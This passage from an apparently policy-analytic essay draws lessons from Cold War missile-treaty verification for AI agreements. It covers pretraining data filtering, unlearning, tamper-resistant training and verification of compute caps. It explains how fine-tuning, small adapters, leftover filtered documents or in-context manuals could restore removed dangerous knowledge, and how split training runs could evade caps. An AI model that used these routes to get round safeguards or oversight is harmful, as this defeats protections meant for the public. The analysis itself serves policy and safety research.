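4. The inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that the missile was not nuclear. They could also use a radiation source to check that the container was not hiding any radiation.

An exhibition covered only one missile, so the treaty added spot checks. At air bases where nuclear cruise missiles were forbidden, inspectors could choose up to three containers or missiles from the weapons storage areas on each visit. They measured a container and held a radiation detector against it, and the hosts had to open it if the detector found radiation. Inspectors could also require the hosts to open three containers declared to hold conventional cruise missiles in every three-year period.

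If a country stored 100 such containers and had put nuclear missiles in ten of them, opening only three at random would find a nuclear missile about 27 percent of the time. If the inspectors opened a container and still could not tell what they were looking at, they could only write that in their report and ask for a photograph.

When they signed, neither side had a missile that qualified as conventional. The United States had cancelled its candidate, a radar-hunting missile called Tacit Rainbow. The procedure is good evidence of what two suspicious governments could agree on, but in 1991 nobody had tried it on a conventional missile.

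It also left out the differences Soviet negotiators had asked for, which would have made it impossible to fit a nuclear warhead in a conventional missile. The United States rejected the idea, so a missile could pass every test at the exhibition and still be convertible.

### Making conversion illegal

START dealt with conversion mostly by forbidding it. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* describes a hierarchy of aircraft. Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles were at the top, followed by bombers with other nuclear weapons, bombers with conventional weapons, training bombers, and former bombers that served as tankers or reconnaissance aircraft. A country could move an aircraft down the hierarchy but generally not back up. One exception preserved the American right to put cruise missiles on the B-1, which had never been declared a cruise missile carrier.

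Other rules made a breach easier to notice. Each country had to keep its nuclear cruise missile carriers, its other nuclear bombers and its conventional bombers at separate bases. It could have no more than 75 conventional, training and former bombers in total. It could declare a bomber conventional only if the type had been in service for more than ten years. The Soviet Union had feared that the United States would call its new B-2 stealth bomber conventional and so keep it out of the count.

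For ballistic missiles, the treaty did require a physical change. A country that took more than two warheads off a missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. But the treaty did not define "platform", let each side decide what to destroy, and provided no way to check. The Soviet Union said it had destroyed every seven-warhead front end for its SS-N-18 missiles, and that the replacements could not carry more than three. The treaty counted each SS-N-18 as carrying three warheads. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no more than its assigned number, but they had to rely on the Soviet Union's statement that it could not carry more.

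According to the American analysis, even a highly intrusive inspection could not establish whether a particular training silo was able to launch a missile. The treaty therefore allowed training silos to have that ability but prohibited putting a real missile in one.

### The B-52s that Russia would not sign off

Governments had once done more to keep a retired launcher from being used again. Lowenthal describes the general procedure in use by 1982. Crews stripped the wiring from a missile silo, cut its power, blew it up and filled the hole with dirt. On a submarine, they either cut out the section with the launch tubes and welded the rest of the hull back together, or removed some of the tubes and welded plates over the gaps.

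New START's conversion rules were far less demanding than those of START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that under these rules the US Air Force had converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons by March 2017. Thirty are in the active fleet, ten are in storage and one crashed.

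On 5 February 2018, the day the treaty's limits took effect, Russia formally notified the United States that it could not confirm that converted bombers and submarine launch tubes had been "rendered incapable of employing" ballistic missiles or nuclear weapons. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint about bombers concerned electronic equipment in the weapons bay. Inspectors could look at the bay but had no procedure for checking whether the electronics still worked.

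American officials have since supplied much of the evidence for Russia's case. The Air Force estimated that making about 30 of the bombers nuclear-capable again would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each. An official in the B-52 programme office called the work "relatively easy", and Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot, described the original conversion as "a hedge against future uncertainty". In December 2024 President Biden signed a law authorising the Air Force to reverse the conversions if New START lapsed, with a deadline of the end of 2029.

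That would raise the number of active nuclear-capable B-52s from 46 to 76. Each can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the fleet's maximum load would rise from 920 to 1,520. Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that the United States has only about 500 of these missiles for the aircraft, so the practical effect would be smaller unless it built more.

This doesn't show that the United States broke the treaty, since the converted bombers may well have been unable to use nuclear weapons on the day of inspection. But under the treaty, Russia was expected to leave 41 aircraft out of its calculations because of a change that cost $150,000 to undo. Inspectors can confirm by sight that a part is missing, but they can't tell how quickly someone could put it back.

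### Two ways to build a convertible missile

OTA worried that a crew might do the same to cruise missiles at sea, converting them from conventional to nuclear out of sight. It described two designs that would make this possible. One is a missile with an exchangeable warhead section, which would let the crew replace a conventional nose with a nuclear one. The other is a conventional warhead with room for an insertable nuclear component, a small nuclear device that turns it into a nuclear warhead. According to unclassified reports, no long-range sea-launched cruise missile on either side had either feature.

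An exchangeable nose is fairly big, but OTA thought that even a concerted search might miss an insertable nuclear component, because a crew could hide it anywhere on the ship and easily shield its radiation. A detector held against the missile would find nothing, since the missile would contain no nuclear material until the crew inserted the component.

Inspectors could still detect the scheme by examining the missile itself. A warhead designed to take a nuclear component needs some structure to receive it, and an X-ray might show that structure even when it is empty. OTA suggested picking deployed missiles at random and X-raying them. This could discourage a country from putting convertible missiles on ships, but it would not show whether the country had secretly developed or stockpiled them, because inspectors could not monitor factories and warehouses well enough.

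OTA also proposed a modest research programme to find out whether engineers could design a verifiably non-convertible cruise missile. Such a design might have helped with air-launched missiles too, but OTA did not say what it would look like. OTA called a ban on convertible missiles necessary but "far from sufficient" for controlling nuclear SLCMs.

A missile can count as "non-convertible" even if conversion is physically possible. If converting a conventional Tomahawk cost more than building a nuclear one, a cheater would build a new missile instead, and further effort to prevent conversion would be wasted. By the same reasoning, a permitted AI model is safe enough from conversion when restoring the forbidden capability costs about as much as getting it some other way.

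### Leaving the knowledge out

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is much like removing a few parts from a B-52. The training falls far short of that standard because the knowledge stays in the weights.

An alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining text in this way builds a tamper-resistant safeguard into open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. If so, filtering comes closer than anything in START to what Soviet negotiators asked for, a permitted variant that its owner cannot readily convert.

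Filtering usually takes more than one step because the documents it looks for are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a billion documents and 100,000 of them would help someone make a pathogen. A quick filter, perhaps a list of technical terms, flags 99 percent of the dangerous documents but also 1 percent of the harmless ones. Removing everything it flags would discard about 10 million harmless documents along with 99,000 dangerous ones. So the developer passes only the flagged documents to a slower, more careful program, which confirms 99 percent of the dangerous ones and clears 95 percent of the harmless ones.

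| | Dangerous documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the original collection | 100,000 | About 1 billion |
| Flagged by the quick filter | 99,000 | 10 million |
| Removed after the second check | 98,010 | 500,000 |
| Still in the training text | 1,990 | Almost all |

The 1,990 remaining documents may or may not matter. Some would probably repeat what the filter removed. A filter built around journal articles might also miss dangerous facts that appear in an unfamiliar form. Changing the form takes little effort, and an appendix to *Deep Ignorance* contains instructions for having a language model rewrite a dense scientific document as a lecture or multiple-choice exam.

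The filter would remove only 500,000 harmless documents in a billion, but most of them would be about biology, because harmless biology is what most resembles dangerous biology. If the collection had 2 million harmless documents on microbiology, the filter might remove a quarter of them. A general test of mathematics, history and coding would show no damage, so anyone measuring what a filtered model has lost should test it on vaccines and hospital infections.

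Another practical drawback of filtering is that it has to happen before training. If governments add a subject to the forbidden list, or someone finds a hole in the filter, the developer has to train a new model from scratch.

Filtering training data also suits some capabilities better than others. Making a particular pathogen depends on specialised facts that most people don't need from a model. Breaking into computer networks depends largely on understanding how software works, so a filter that removed enough text to prevent a model from learning to do it would also leave the model unable to program, and programming is much of what customers pay for.

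### Removing it afterwards

Unlearning tries to take knowledge out of a model that has already been trained. In the simplest version, the developer continues training but reverses the goal for the forbidden subject. The training program adjusts the weights to reduce errors on ordinary text while increasing errors on forbidden text. With *w* for the weights, it tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

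error on ordinary text(*w*) − λ × error on forbidden text(*w*)

The number λ sets how strongly the program acts to remove the knowledge. Setting it too low leaves the knowledge in the model, while setting it too high makes the model worse at related subjects.

This is far cheaper than training a new model, but it rewards the model only for getting forbidden text wrong. Training can therefore block the model's access to the underlying knowledge without removing it, much as the Air Force left most of the B-52 unchanged.

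Testers can look for hidden knowledge by trying to bring it back. Suppose they have 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each about a separate forbidden fact, with four possible answers. The original model gets 75 percent right. After unlearning, it gets 27 percent, barely better than guessing. The testers then fine-tune it on the answers to 800 of the questions and test it on the other 200. As long as none of those 200 answers follow from the 800, a model that lacked the knowledge would stay near 25 percent. If the score jumps to 65 percent, the model has recovered 38 of the 48 points it lost, and that knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

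Tamper-resistant training tries to make such a recovery harder. During training, the developer repeatedly takes a copy of the model, fine-tunes it on forbidden material as an attacker would, and measures how much it has regained. The program then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will work less well. The quantity to minimise becomes:

error on ordinary text(*w*) + λ × forbidden score after attack(*w*)

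The weakness of this method is that the developer can practise only against attacks it has thought of, and has to keep most of them short because each one takes computing time. An attacker can train for longer, use different text or change the settings. Even if one attack fails, another may work, just as a model that fails a capability test may still have the capability.

### How much fine-tuning is enough

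Claims about these safeguards therefore need to include the amount of fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand. The table converts that amount into chips and days for a model with 100 billion weights, using the rule of six operations per weight per token and the H100 speed assumed for the counting rules above.

| Forbidden text used for fine-tuning | Operations | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
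|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2 days | 25 minutes |
| 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 22 days | 4 hours |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 7 months | 42 hours |
| Training a new model on 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 119 years | 347 days |

A safeguard that withstood a billion tokens would stop most hobbyists. It would delay a small team with eight chips for a weekend, and inspectors have almost no chance of finding a cluster that small. Even a safeguard a hundred times as strong would delay an undeclared site with 1,000 chips by less than two days.

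However, an attacker trying to convert a filtered model may find suitable text scarcer than chips. Probably few forbidden subjects have 100 billion tokens of text written about them, so the attacker would have to repeat the existing text or get another model to write more. But the 98,010 documents that the developer's own filter rejected are close to ideal for teaching the model what it lacks, so whoever runs the filter has to destroy or guard them.

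The attacker can also store the result of fine-tuning separately from the model. A common method trains only a small extra set of weights, called an adapter, which software combines with the main model when it runs. An adapter can be a hundredth of the model's size or less. It is the closest thing in AI to OTA's insertable nuclear component, a small item, stored elsewhere, that converts a permitted system in moments. OTA could at least hope to find the empty structure in the missile meant to hold the component. A model needs no special structure to accept an adapter, so an inspection of the permitted model would show nothing unusual.

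For a treaty, the difficulty of converting a permitted model matters only relative to the easiest other way of getting the forbidden knowledge. If an equally good model with that knowledge is already available to download, making the permitted model harder to convert protects nobody. This is an argument for applying a removal rule to every developer of capable models at once, before one of them publishes a model that still has the knowledge.

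### Showing an outsider that it is gone

In START's exhibitions, the owner explained what made the permitted missile different and let the inspectors measure it. An AI developer could begin similarly, by training two small models with the same method, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and letting inspectors fine-tune both on a few forbidden facts. If the filter works, the filtered model should need more fine-tuning because it has to learn each fact from scratch. The inspectors would then know how a model responds to fine-tuning when it hasn't learned the facts before, and could compare the full-sized model against it.

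An exhibition like this shows that the method can work, but not that the developer used it on the model in question. To check that, inspectors would need the training text. The developer could record a hash of the whole collection before training, and inspectors could later run their own filter over the collection or check a sample by hand. In the example above, 1,990 dangerous documents remain in a billion, or about one in 500,000. A random sample of 1.5 million documents would contain about three. If a careless developer had left 20,000, the sample would contain about 30. Inspectors could tell those two developers apart, though they would need a program to read most of the sample.

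Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model was trained only on that collection of text, perhaps by rerunning parts of the training on chips that both sides guard. They would have to do this without taking the developer's training text, which is among its most valuable secrets, or revealing exactly what their own government considers dangerous.

These checks cover one model's history up to the moment of inspection. The next day, the developer can copy the weights and fine-tune the copy. START's inspectors had the same problem with the missiles they did not open, but a government needed a nuclear warhead for every missile it converted, whereas a developer who has converted one copy of a model can duplicate it without repeating the work.

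### Handing the model the missing pages

Someone may not need to convert the model, because language models can use information from a prompt or a search tool. A 300-page manual is roughly 150,000 tokens. A model with 100 billion weights can process it with about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes one H100 about 75 seconds. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes 20,000 times as much computation, and the user would have to know how to do it.

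Reading a manual is not quite as good as having learned the subject. A model with no background in virology may misread a specialist protocol or fail to notice that a step is missing. This is probably less of a problem for models that are better at reasoning from unfamiliar material, and that ability has been improving.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can at least screen what users paste in and what the search tool fetches, but nobody can do that once the weights are public or a government has them.

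So removal helps most against people who have neither the documents nor the expertise to use them. It could make a publicly available model much less useful to a lone amateur who wants to make a pathogen. But a treaty between governments would have to restrain state weapons laboratories, which already have the documents, employ people who understand them and can afford to fine-tune a model.

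## Exclusions and bans on whole classes

Inspectors need to tell permitted variants from forbidden ones only if a treaty treats them differently. Negotiators can avoid this problem by leaving a weapon out of the treaty, banning every variant of it, or keeping it out of certain places or uses. These options are easier to verify, but they leave some dangerous items alone, forbid some harmless ones, or both.

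### The Backfire bargain

The United States kept nuclear SLCMs out of START partly because it did not consider them strategic weapons, an objection that could not have been resolved with any detector.

According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, the two sides also left out the Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber known in the West as the Backfire. The United States wanted to count it as a heavy bomber, but the Soviet Union insisted, as it had during SALT II, that it was not one. Looking at the aircraft could not settle the dispute, because a bomber's range depends on its load, how it flies and whether it can refuel in the air.

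Moscow got the exclusion by making two politically binding promises, to last as long as the treaty:

- It would not give the Backfire the ability to fly between continents, whether by equipping it for refuelling in flight or in any other way.
- It would have no more than 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy.

The numbers were separate limits, so 250 naval aircraft would have broken the promise even if the air force had only 100. A single limit of 500 would have let Moscow move aircraft from hunting ships to bombing targets on land.

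Satellites can count bombers on airfields, and refuelling equipment is usually visible on the outside of an aircraft. The United States could therefore check much of what it got in exchange for leaving the Backfire out, but it could not do the same for the ceiling of 880 on nuclear SLCMs. The main weakness was that a country could reinstall refuelling equipment in a crisis.

An excluded weapon also matters more as a treaty makes deeper cuts to the weapons it covers. A force of 880 SLCMs would have added about 15 percent to START's limit of 6,000 warheads, 25 percent to the upper limit of 3,500 planned for its successor, START II, and 88 percent to a limit of 1,000. OTA thought that hundreds of secret SLCMs might not be alarming at START II levels, but that governments would probably have to limit the missiles explicitly if they made much deeper cuts or if more nuclear powers acquired SLCMs.

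### An AI agreement that leaves capability out

Governments could leave capability out of an AI agreement too, and limit things that outsiders can see, so that no capability test is needed. They might cap the number of advanced chips in each country's data centres, or promise not to publish the weights of large models. The promise not to publish would be easy to check, because anybody can download a published model.

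However, an excluded capability can grow much faster than an excluded missile force. A nuclear Tomahawk was about as dangerous in 1994 as in 1991. If developers kept getting six times as much out of each operation every year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, in three years a country could do with a million chips what would take 216 million today. The agreement might still be worth having, since fewer chips would mean fewer large projects and fewer copies of a dangerous model running at once. But it would give little protection to a government worried about one model that can design a pathogen.

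### The INF Treaty's ban on every variant

According to NTI, the United States and the Soviet Union clarified in 1988, while ratifying the INF Treaty, that its ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres applied whether the warhead was nuclear, conventional or "exotic". An inspector who found a ground-launched Tomahawk therefore did not need a radiation detector to tell whether it was banned.

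The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains that if one missile of a type fell within the banned range, the treaty banned every missile of that type. If a country had tested a launcher with a banned missile, the treaty also banned every launcher of that type. Once the deadline for destroying them had passed, finding a single banned missile or launcher was enough to prove a violation, whereas under a ceiling of 880 missiles, finding even 500 would not prove one.

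Negotiators avoided arguments about the range of existing missiles by listing the missiles by name. One was the Soviet SS-23, or Oka. NTI reports that, in the Soviet view, no test of the Oka had ever reached 500 kilometres, and it was listed only because the United States insisted. The list simplified verification, but the Soviet Union may have destroyed a missile that the treaty's general definition would have allowed.

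In total, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Critics of the treaty worried that it would ban missiles NATO had not yet built. The Los Angeles Times' *Cruise Missile Ban Skews Ground Forces’ Balance*, an opinion article from shortly before the signing, argued that NATO needed conventional ground-launched cruise missiles to hit Soviet reinforcements far behind the front. It said that aircraft on their airfields and ships at sea would be vulnerable, and that submarines would be safer but too expensive a way to launch the thousands of missiles NATO would need. The article also warned that Moscow could stockpile banned missiles by calling them sea-launched, then fire them from land.

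The first argument was reasonable, but it concerned a future weapon. All 464 ground-launched cruise missiles that NATO had planned to deploy were nuclear. A similar ban at sea would have taken away conventional missiles that the US Navy already had. According to OTA, these included 527 anti-ship Tomahawks and 975 conventional land-attack ones before the 1991 Gulf War. Many analysts thought that losing conventional missiles was the greatest potential drawback of limiting nuclear SLCMs. The United States could accept a class ban on land partly because it kept similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

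### A banned missile among permitted relatives

The article's second warning was close to what the United States later accused Russia of doing. The INF Treaty allowed a country to test sea- and air-launched missiles from land if it used a fixed launcher built only for tests. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a November 2018 statement, describes how Russia used this exception to develop the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile.

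Russia probably began the project by the mid-2000s. The design bureau, Novator, was also working on permitted missiles that closely resembled it. According to the statement, Russia divided the flight tests into two kinds:

1. It fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. This would have been legal for a missile intended for ships or aircraft.
2. It fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres. This would have been legal for a short-range ground-launched missile.

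Together, the tests showed that the missile could fly a banned distance and that Russia could launch it from a vehicle. American intelligence had to recognise that both kinds of test involved the same missile, even though Russia was also testing related missiles that were permitted at the same site.

The United States has not published how it did this. The treaty's inspections had ended in May 2001, so it had to rely on its own intelligence. It told Russia that it knew the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian name for the launcher's chassis. The Congressional Research Service gives dates, some from press reports, that show how long the process took.

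| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | American officials notice activity that may break the treaty |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | It publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia reportedly deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's name |
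| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

Russia denied everything and asked for more details, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence saw as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. After the United States published the missile's name, Russia admitted that it existed but said its longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres.

In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate that it could not fly a banned distance. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed its canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728 because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials replied that nobody could tell from a canister how far a missile flies. A demonstration flight would not have settled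 the matter either, since Russia could have flown the missile less than its full range. Measuring the fuel tank and engine might have helped, but only if both sides agreed that the missile being measured was the one Russia had deployed.

As intended, the class ban meant that nobody had to argue about the 9M729's warhead. American intelligence thought the missile could carry either a nuclear or a conventional one. The dispute was about whether the missile belonged to the banned class, which depended on its range and where its owner meant to base it.

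Russia had a complaint about those limits too. The United States had installed Mk 41 launchers on land in Romania for missile defence, and the Navy used the same kind of launcher to fire Tomahawks from ships. As part of its January offer, Russia wanted the United States to demonstrate that nobody could convert the Romanian launchers to fire banned missiles. American intelligence called Russia's accusations false, but a satellite photograph of the launcher could not have proved them false.

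The treaty's compliance commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without making progress. Congress funded research on an American missile of the same range, and the Trump administration announced economic measures against companies involved in the Russian programme. In October 2018 President Trump said the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russia's violation and China, which had never joined.

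If the American account is right, verification met the usual standard. The United States detected the violation years before Russia deployed the missile, and Defense Secretary James Mattis told the Senate in 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". But nothing in the treaty could make Russia accept the finding, and much of the evidence is still secret.

### A ban on large training runs

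The nearest AI equivalent is a halt on all training above a certain size. In 2025 Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, before it is safe. Scher describes its two main parts as controls on chips and restrictions on research. Under the agreement, companies could keep offering existing models but not do research to make more capable ones.

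*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a similar agreement that caps the computation used to train a model. A developer could not exceed the cap even to train a model for finding cancer drugs. Inspectors would therefore not have to determine what a model could do, and a single training run over the cap would prove a violation.

The table shows how evidence becomes simpler as a ban becomes broader. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is an invented example.

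| Rule | What would prove a violation | What permitted uses would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| No model that can help design a pathogen | A successful capability test, which the developer could dispute | Some biology research |
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | One larger run | All work that needs a larger new model |
| No advanced AI chips | One chip | Nearly all large-scale AI, including existing services |

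The middle rule resembles the INF Treaty in what it would take away. Hospitals and programmers would keep the models they already use, much as NATO kept its existing conventional missiles, but they would lose models that nobody has trained yet. Finke expects governments to value the lost economic growth highly, so this could still be a much larger sacrifice than giving up a conventional missile.

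It would also have similar weak points. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²³ operations, just below the limit. It gives the weights to a second company, which trains the model with another 9 × 10²³ and calls this fine-tuning. Each run is legal, like each of the 9M729's flight tests, but the finished model has used almost twice the permitted total. The rule would have to cover the total computation that went into a set of weights, whoever did it, so inspectors would need to know each model's history.

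Permitted work could hide forbidden training too. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which from outside a data centre may look a lot like serving customers. A government that allowed existing services to continue would have to check that the operator wasn't also using the answers for training.

### Restricting research as well

A limit on training computation would not stop progress, which is why the draft agreement also restricts research. If efficiency improved sixfold a year for five years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve as much as one of about 7.8 × 10²⁷ today, though that estimate is probably too high for such small runs.

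Scher speculatively guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, five years at 10 percent would bring the same improvement as six months do now, about 2.4-fold. The guess also depends on people still doing most of the work. Thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so inspectors could realistically watch many of them, but AI systems that do research are much easier to copy and hide.

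Verifying a research ban would also bring back the problem that the limit on training was supposed to avoid. The draft agreement distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which scientists could continue under supervision. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden improvement in training methods from permitted work on, say, making a model's reasoning easier to follow. Scher lists 28 measures that might help to enforce such a distinction, but doesn't try to define it.

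Some ways of verifying AI models have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site at short notice if a member government requests it, although none has. An AI system could also read a company's code and report only possible violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown the system all its code and hadn't found a way to mislead it.

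### How a halt could end

The INF Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice. Finke expects most governments to want a way out of an AI halt, because it would limit computation, which is only a proxy for danger. If researchers learned to train large models safely, the limit would needlessly keep forbidding useful models.

Finke examined agreements including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate change. They mainly say how a country may leave if it is dissatisfied, and none of them sets out particular conditions that would end the whole agreement. For AI, Finke recommends the following:

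- The agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit.
- The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.
- A member could leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

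The four months are based on how quickly a rival could build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the newcomer caught up. If there were no such country, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

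That notice period protects a member from outsiders better than it protects members from each other. A government could build its data centres and plan its training before giving notice. With 10,000 H100s, it could then finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations 29 days after its obligations ended. Its rivals would have about five months from the announcement to respond, but they could use that time only if they already had chips and a plan.

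Finke also considers banning specific capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself or carry out cyberattacks without help. Such a ban might never need relaxing, because it would target the danger directly. But nobody has yet found a way to define levels of capability that would hold up against a developer trying to evade the rule. The limit on computation does need a way to be relaxed, because computation is only a stand-in, easier to verify than the capabilities governments are worried about.

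### Keeping nuclear missiles out of certain places

A narrower ban covers a weapon only in certain places. During START, some American analysts proposed banning nuclear SLCMs from surface ships while allowing them on declared submarines. Conventional SLCMs could have stayed on both. One advantage, according to OTA, was that neither side would have had to let inspectors onto its submarines or into its factories and storage sites. OTA also thought that a country allowed to put nuclear missiles on submarines would have had less reason to cheat, and that a violation worth the trouble would probably have involved many missiles.

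Supporters also argued that surface ships were a bad place for nuclear weapons. American and Soviet ships were likely to meet in a crisis, and a captain who feared losing nuclear weapons might feel pressure to use them. Nuclear weapons also needed space, maintenance and guards that a ship could devote to conventional weapons instead.

Opponents answered that the Soviet Union could still put a militarily significant number of nuclear SLCMs on submarines and could quickly return them to surface ships, whose launchers fired both nuclear and conventional missiles. The two sides would have given up different things, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear land-attack SLCMs on its surface ships. Inspectors would still have needed to distinguish nuclear from conventional missiles on those ships, but finding a single nuclear missile would have proved a violation.

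START barred countries from storing long-range nuclear ALCMs within 100 kilometres of a base for bombers that carried other nuclear weapons, and from storing any nuclear weapons for heavy bombers within 100 kilometres of a base for conventional heavy bombers. To arm bombers with weapons they weren't allowed to carry, a country would have had to move either the weapons or the aircraft. A lorry could cover the distance in a couple of hours, so the rule gave little warning by itself. But inspectors who found even one nuclear missile at a conventional bomber base would have known it was a violation, because none were allowed there.

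A ban limited to one region can also shift the danger to another. The National Interest's *Could a U.S.-Russian Deployment Ban Avoid a Nuclear Arms Race in Europe?* describes how the Reagan administration considered banning intermediate-range missiles only from Europe while the Soviet Union was resisting a complete ban. Japan objected fiercely because the Soviets could have pointed the missiles at Japan instead, and the administration dropped the idea.

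An AI model is much harder to keep out of a place. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, a terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes to cross START's 100 kilometres, or any other distance. The model doesn't need to move, because somebody at a military base can send questions to a data centre in another country. Governments would do better to apply such a rule to chips and require every large group of them to be at a registered site. An unregistered site would be a violation whatever it was running, though a small one would still be hard to find.

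### Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches

Governments could instead exclude AI from particular uses. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such a rule would not restrict civilian users such as hospitals and banks, and even most of the armed forces could go on using the same models.

It is also almost impossible to inspect. No nuclear power would let a rival examine the software in its command centre, which would be even more sensitive than a submarine. A government might demonstrate one physical step, such as two officers having to turn keys before a missile can launch. That would be good evidence that software could not launch the missile alone, provided the equipment shown was the equipment in use.

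But the officers may still depend on AI. Suppose a model classifies the radar data as an attack and recommends a launch. With 15 minutes or less before submarine-launched missiles arrive, a president may have little basis for disagreeing. A person would still make the decision, as the rule requires, but would base it mostly on the model's analysis. A stricter rule could keep AI out of early warning too, but then governments would lose a tool that might help them recognise a false alarm.

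Governments have less temptation to cheat on a promise not to let software start a nuclear war than they had with SLCMs. They have their own reasons not to let that happen, so they may keep the promise without inspection. For the same reason, the promise may do little to change their behavior.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have more reason to cheat on a rule for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Diplomats have discussed rules for these weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, and a group of government experts is working on a text. The United States and Russia have resisted making the rules legally binding.

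A class ban would have to cover all armed drones, because the same aircraft can fly under remote control or choose its own targets, depending on its software. Finding a single armed drone would then prove a violation. Armed forces that already rely on remotely controlled drones would almost certainly reject such a ban, much as the US Navy would have rejected a ban on all its Tomahawks.

The experts could instead ban some uses, such as attacking people without human approval, or allow autonomous weapons only in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. Armies could keep their drones, but other governments would usually have no evidence of a violation until after an attack. A drone that kept pursuing a moving vehicle after jamming cut its radio link was probably steering itself, unless it was trailing a control cable. But a person might still have approved the target before the link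 failed. Investigators who recovered the drone might find targeting software on board, but the same software could also be used in a permitted mode where an operator approves each attack.

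## Reciprocal restraint without verification

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to verify limits on nuclear sea-launched cruise missiles (SLCMs), but within ten weeks of signing START, both promised to take the missiles off their ships.

On 27 September 1991, President Bush announced on television that the US Navy would bring its tactical nuclear weapons ashore. Officials normally used "tactical" for short-range weapons, but they stretched it to include the nuclear Tomahawk. According to OTA, the order also covered nuclear depth charges and the nuclear bombs on aircraft carriers. The Tomahawks went to secure storage sites in the United States. Bush said he expected a Soviet response but did not make the withdrawal conditional on one.

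Gorbachev's statement came about a week later. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* dates it to 4 October, while OTA and Air & Space Forces Magazine give 5 October. Gorbachev promised to remove all tactical nuclear weapons from Soviet ships and submarines, and to destroy the army's nuclear artillery shells and land mines. The National Security Archive (2016) reports that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

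Neither government promised to destroy its SLCMs or to stop making them or designing new ones. Each kept a stock on shore that it could load back onto its ships, and nobody would inspect the ships to check that the missiles were gone. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* (Sokov and Potter, 2018) treats the episode as the most relevant example of arms reductions that leaders can make without a vote in the legislature.

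### Why Washington stopped insisting on verification

The Bush administration had called limits on these missiles "inherently unverifiable". Detectors had not improved since July, but the administration had changed its view of what it stood to lose.

The weapons had little value to the Navy, which had already retired three other nuclear weapons, two for use against submarines and one against aircraft. Paul Warnke, chief arms negotiator under President Carter, told the Los Angeles Times that the withdrawal was useful "but it doesn't cost us a damn thing". The Navy also didn't have to give up any conventional Tomahawks or let inspectors aboard its ships, both of which American officials had feared a treaty on nuclear SLCMs would require.

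American officials were also more worried about who controlled Soviet weapons than about a Soviet attack. After the failed coup in August, some Soviet republics announced plans for their own armed forces, and officials feared these republics might refuse to leave the nuclear weapons on their territory under Moscow's control. Battlefield weapons were the main concern because they were numerous and widely scattered. OTA thought naval weapons posed a similar but smaller problem, and mentioned speculation that Bush included them because Soviet leaders had long wanted limits on them.

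Partial compliance was enough for this purpose. If Moscow moved nine in ten of its scattered warheads into guarded storage, thieves and rebels would have far fewer to seize, even if the navy secretly kept the rest at sea.

Finally, cheating looked both less likely and less harmful. Besides technical feasibility, the factors OTA listed for weighing a cheating scenario were the risk of getting caught, the cost and difficulty of the deception, the military advantage and the other side's inclination to cheat. By late 1991 the Soviet Union was short of money and hoping for Western aid, and its press had become independent enough to expose a violation. OTA inferred that Bush thought secret SLCMs were relatively unimportant.

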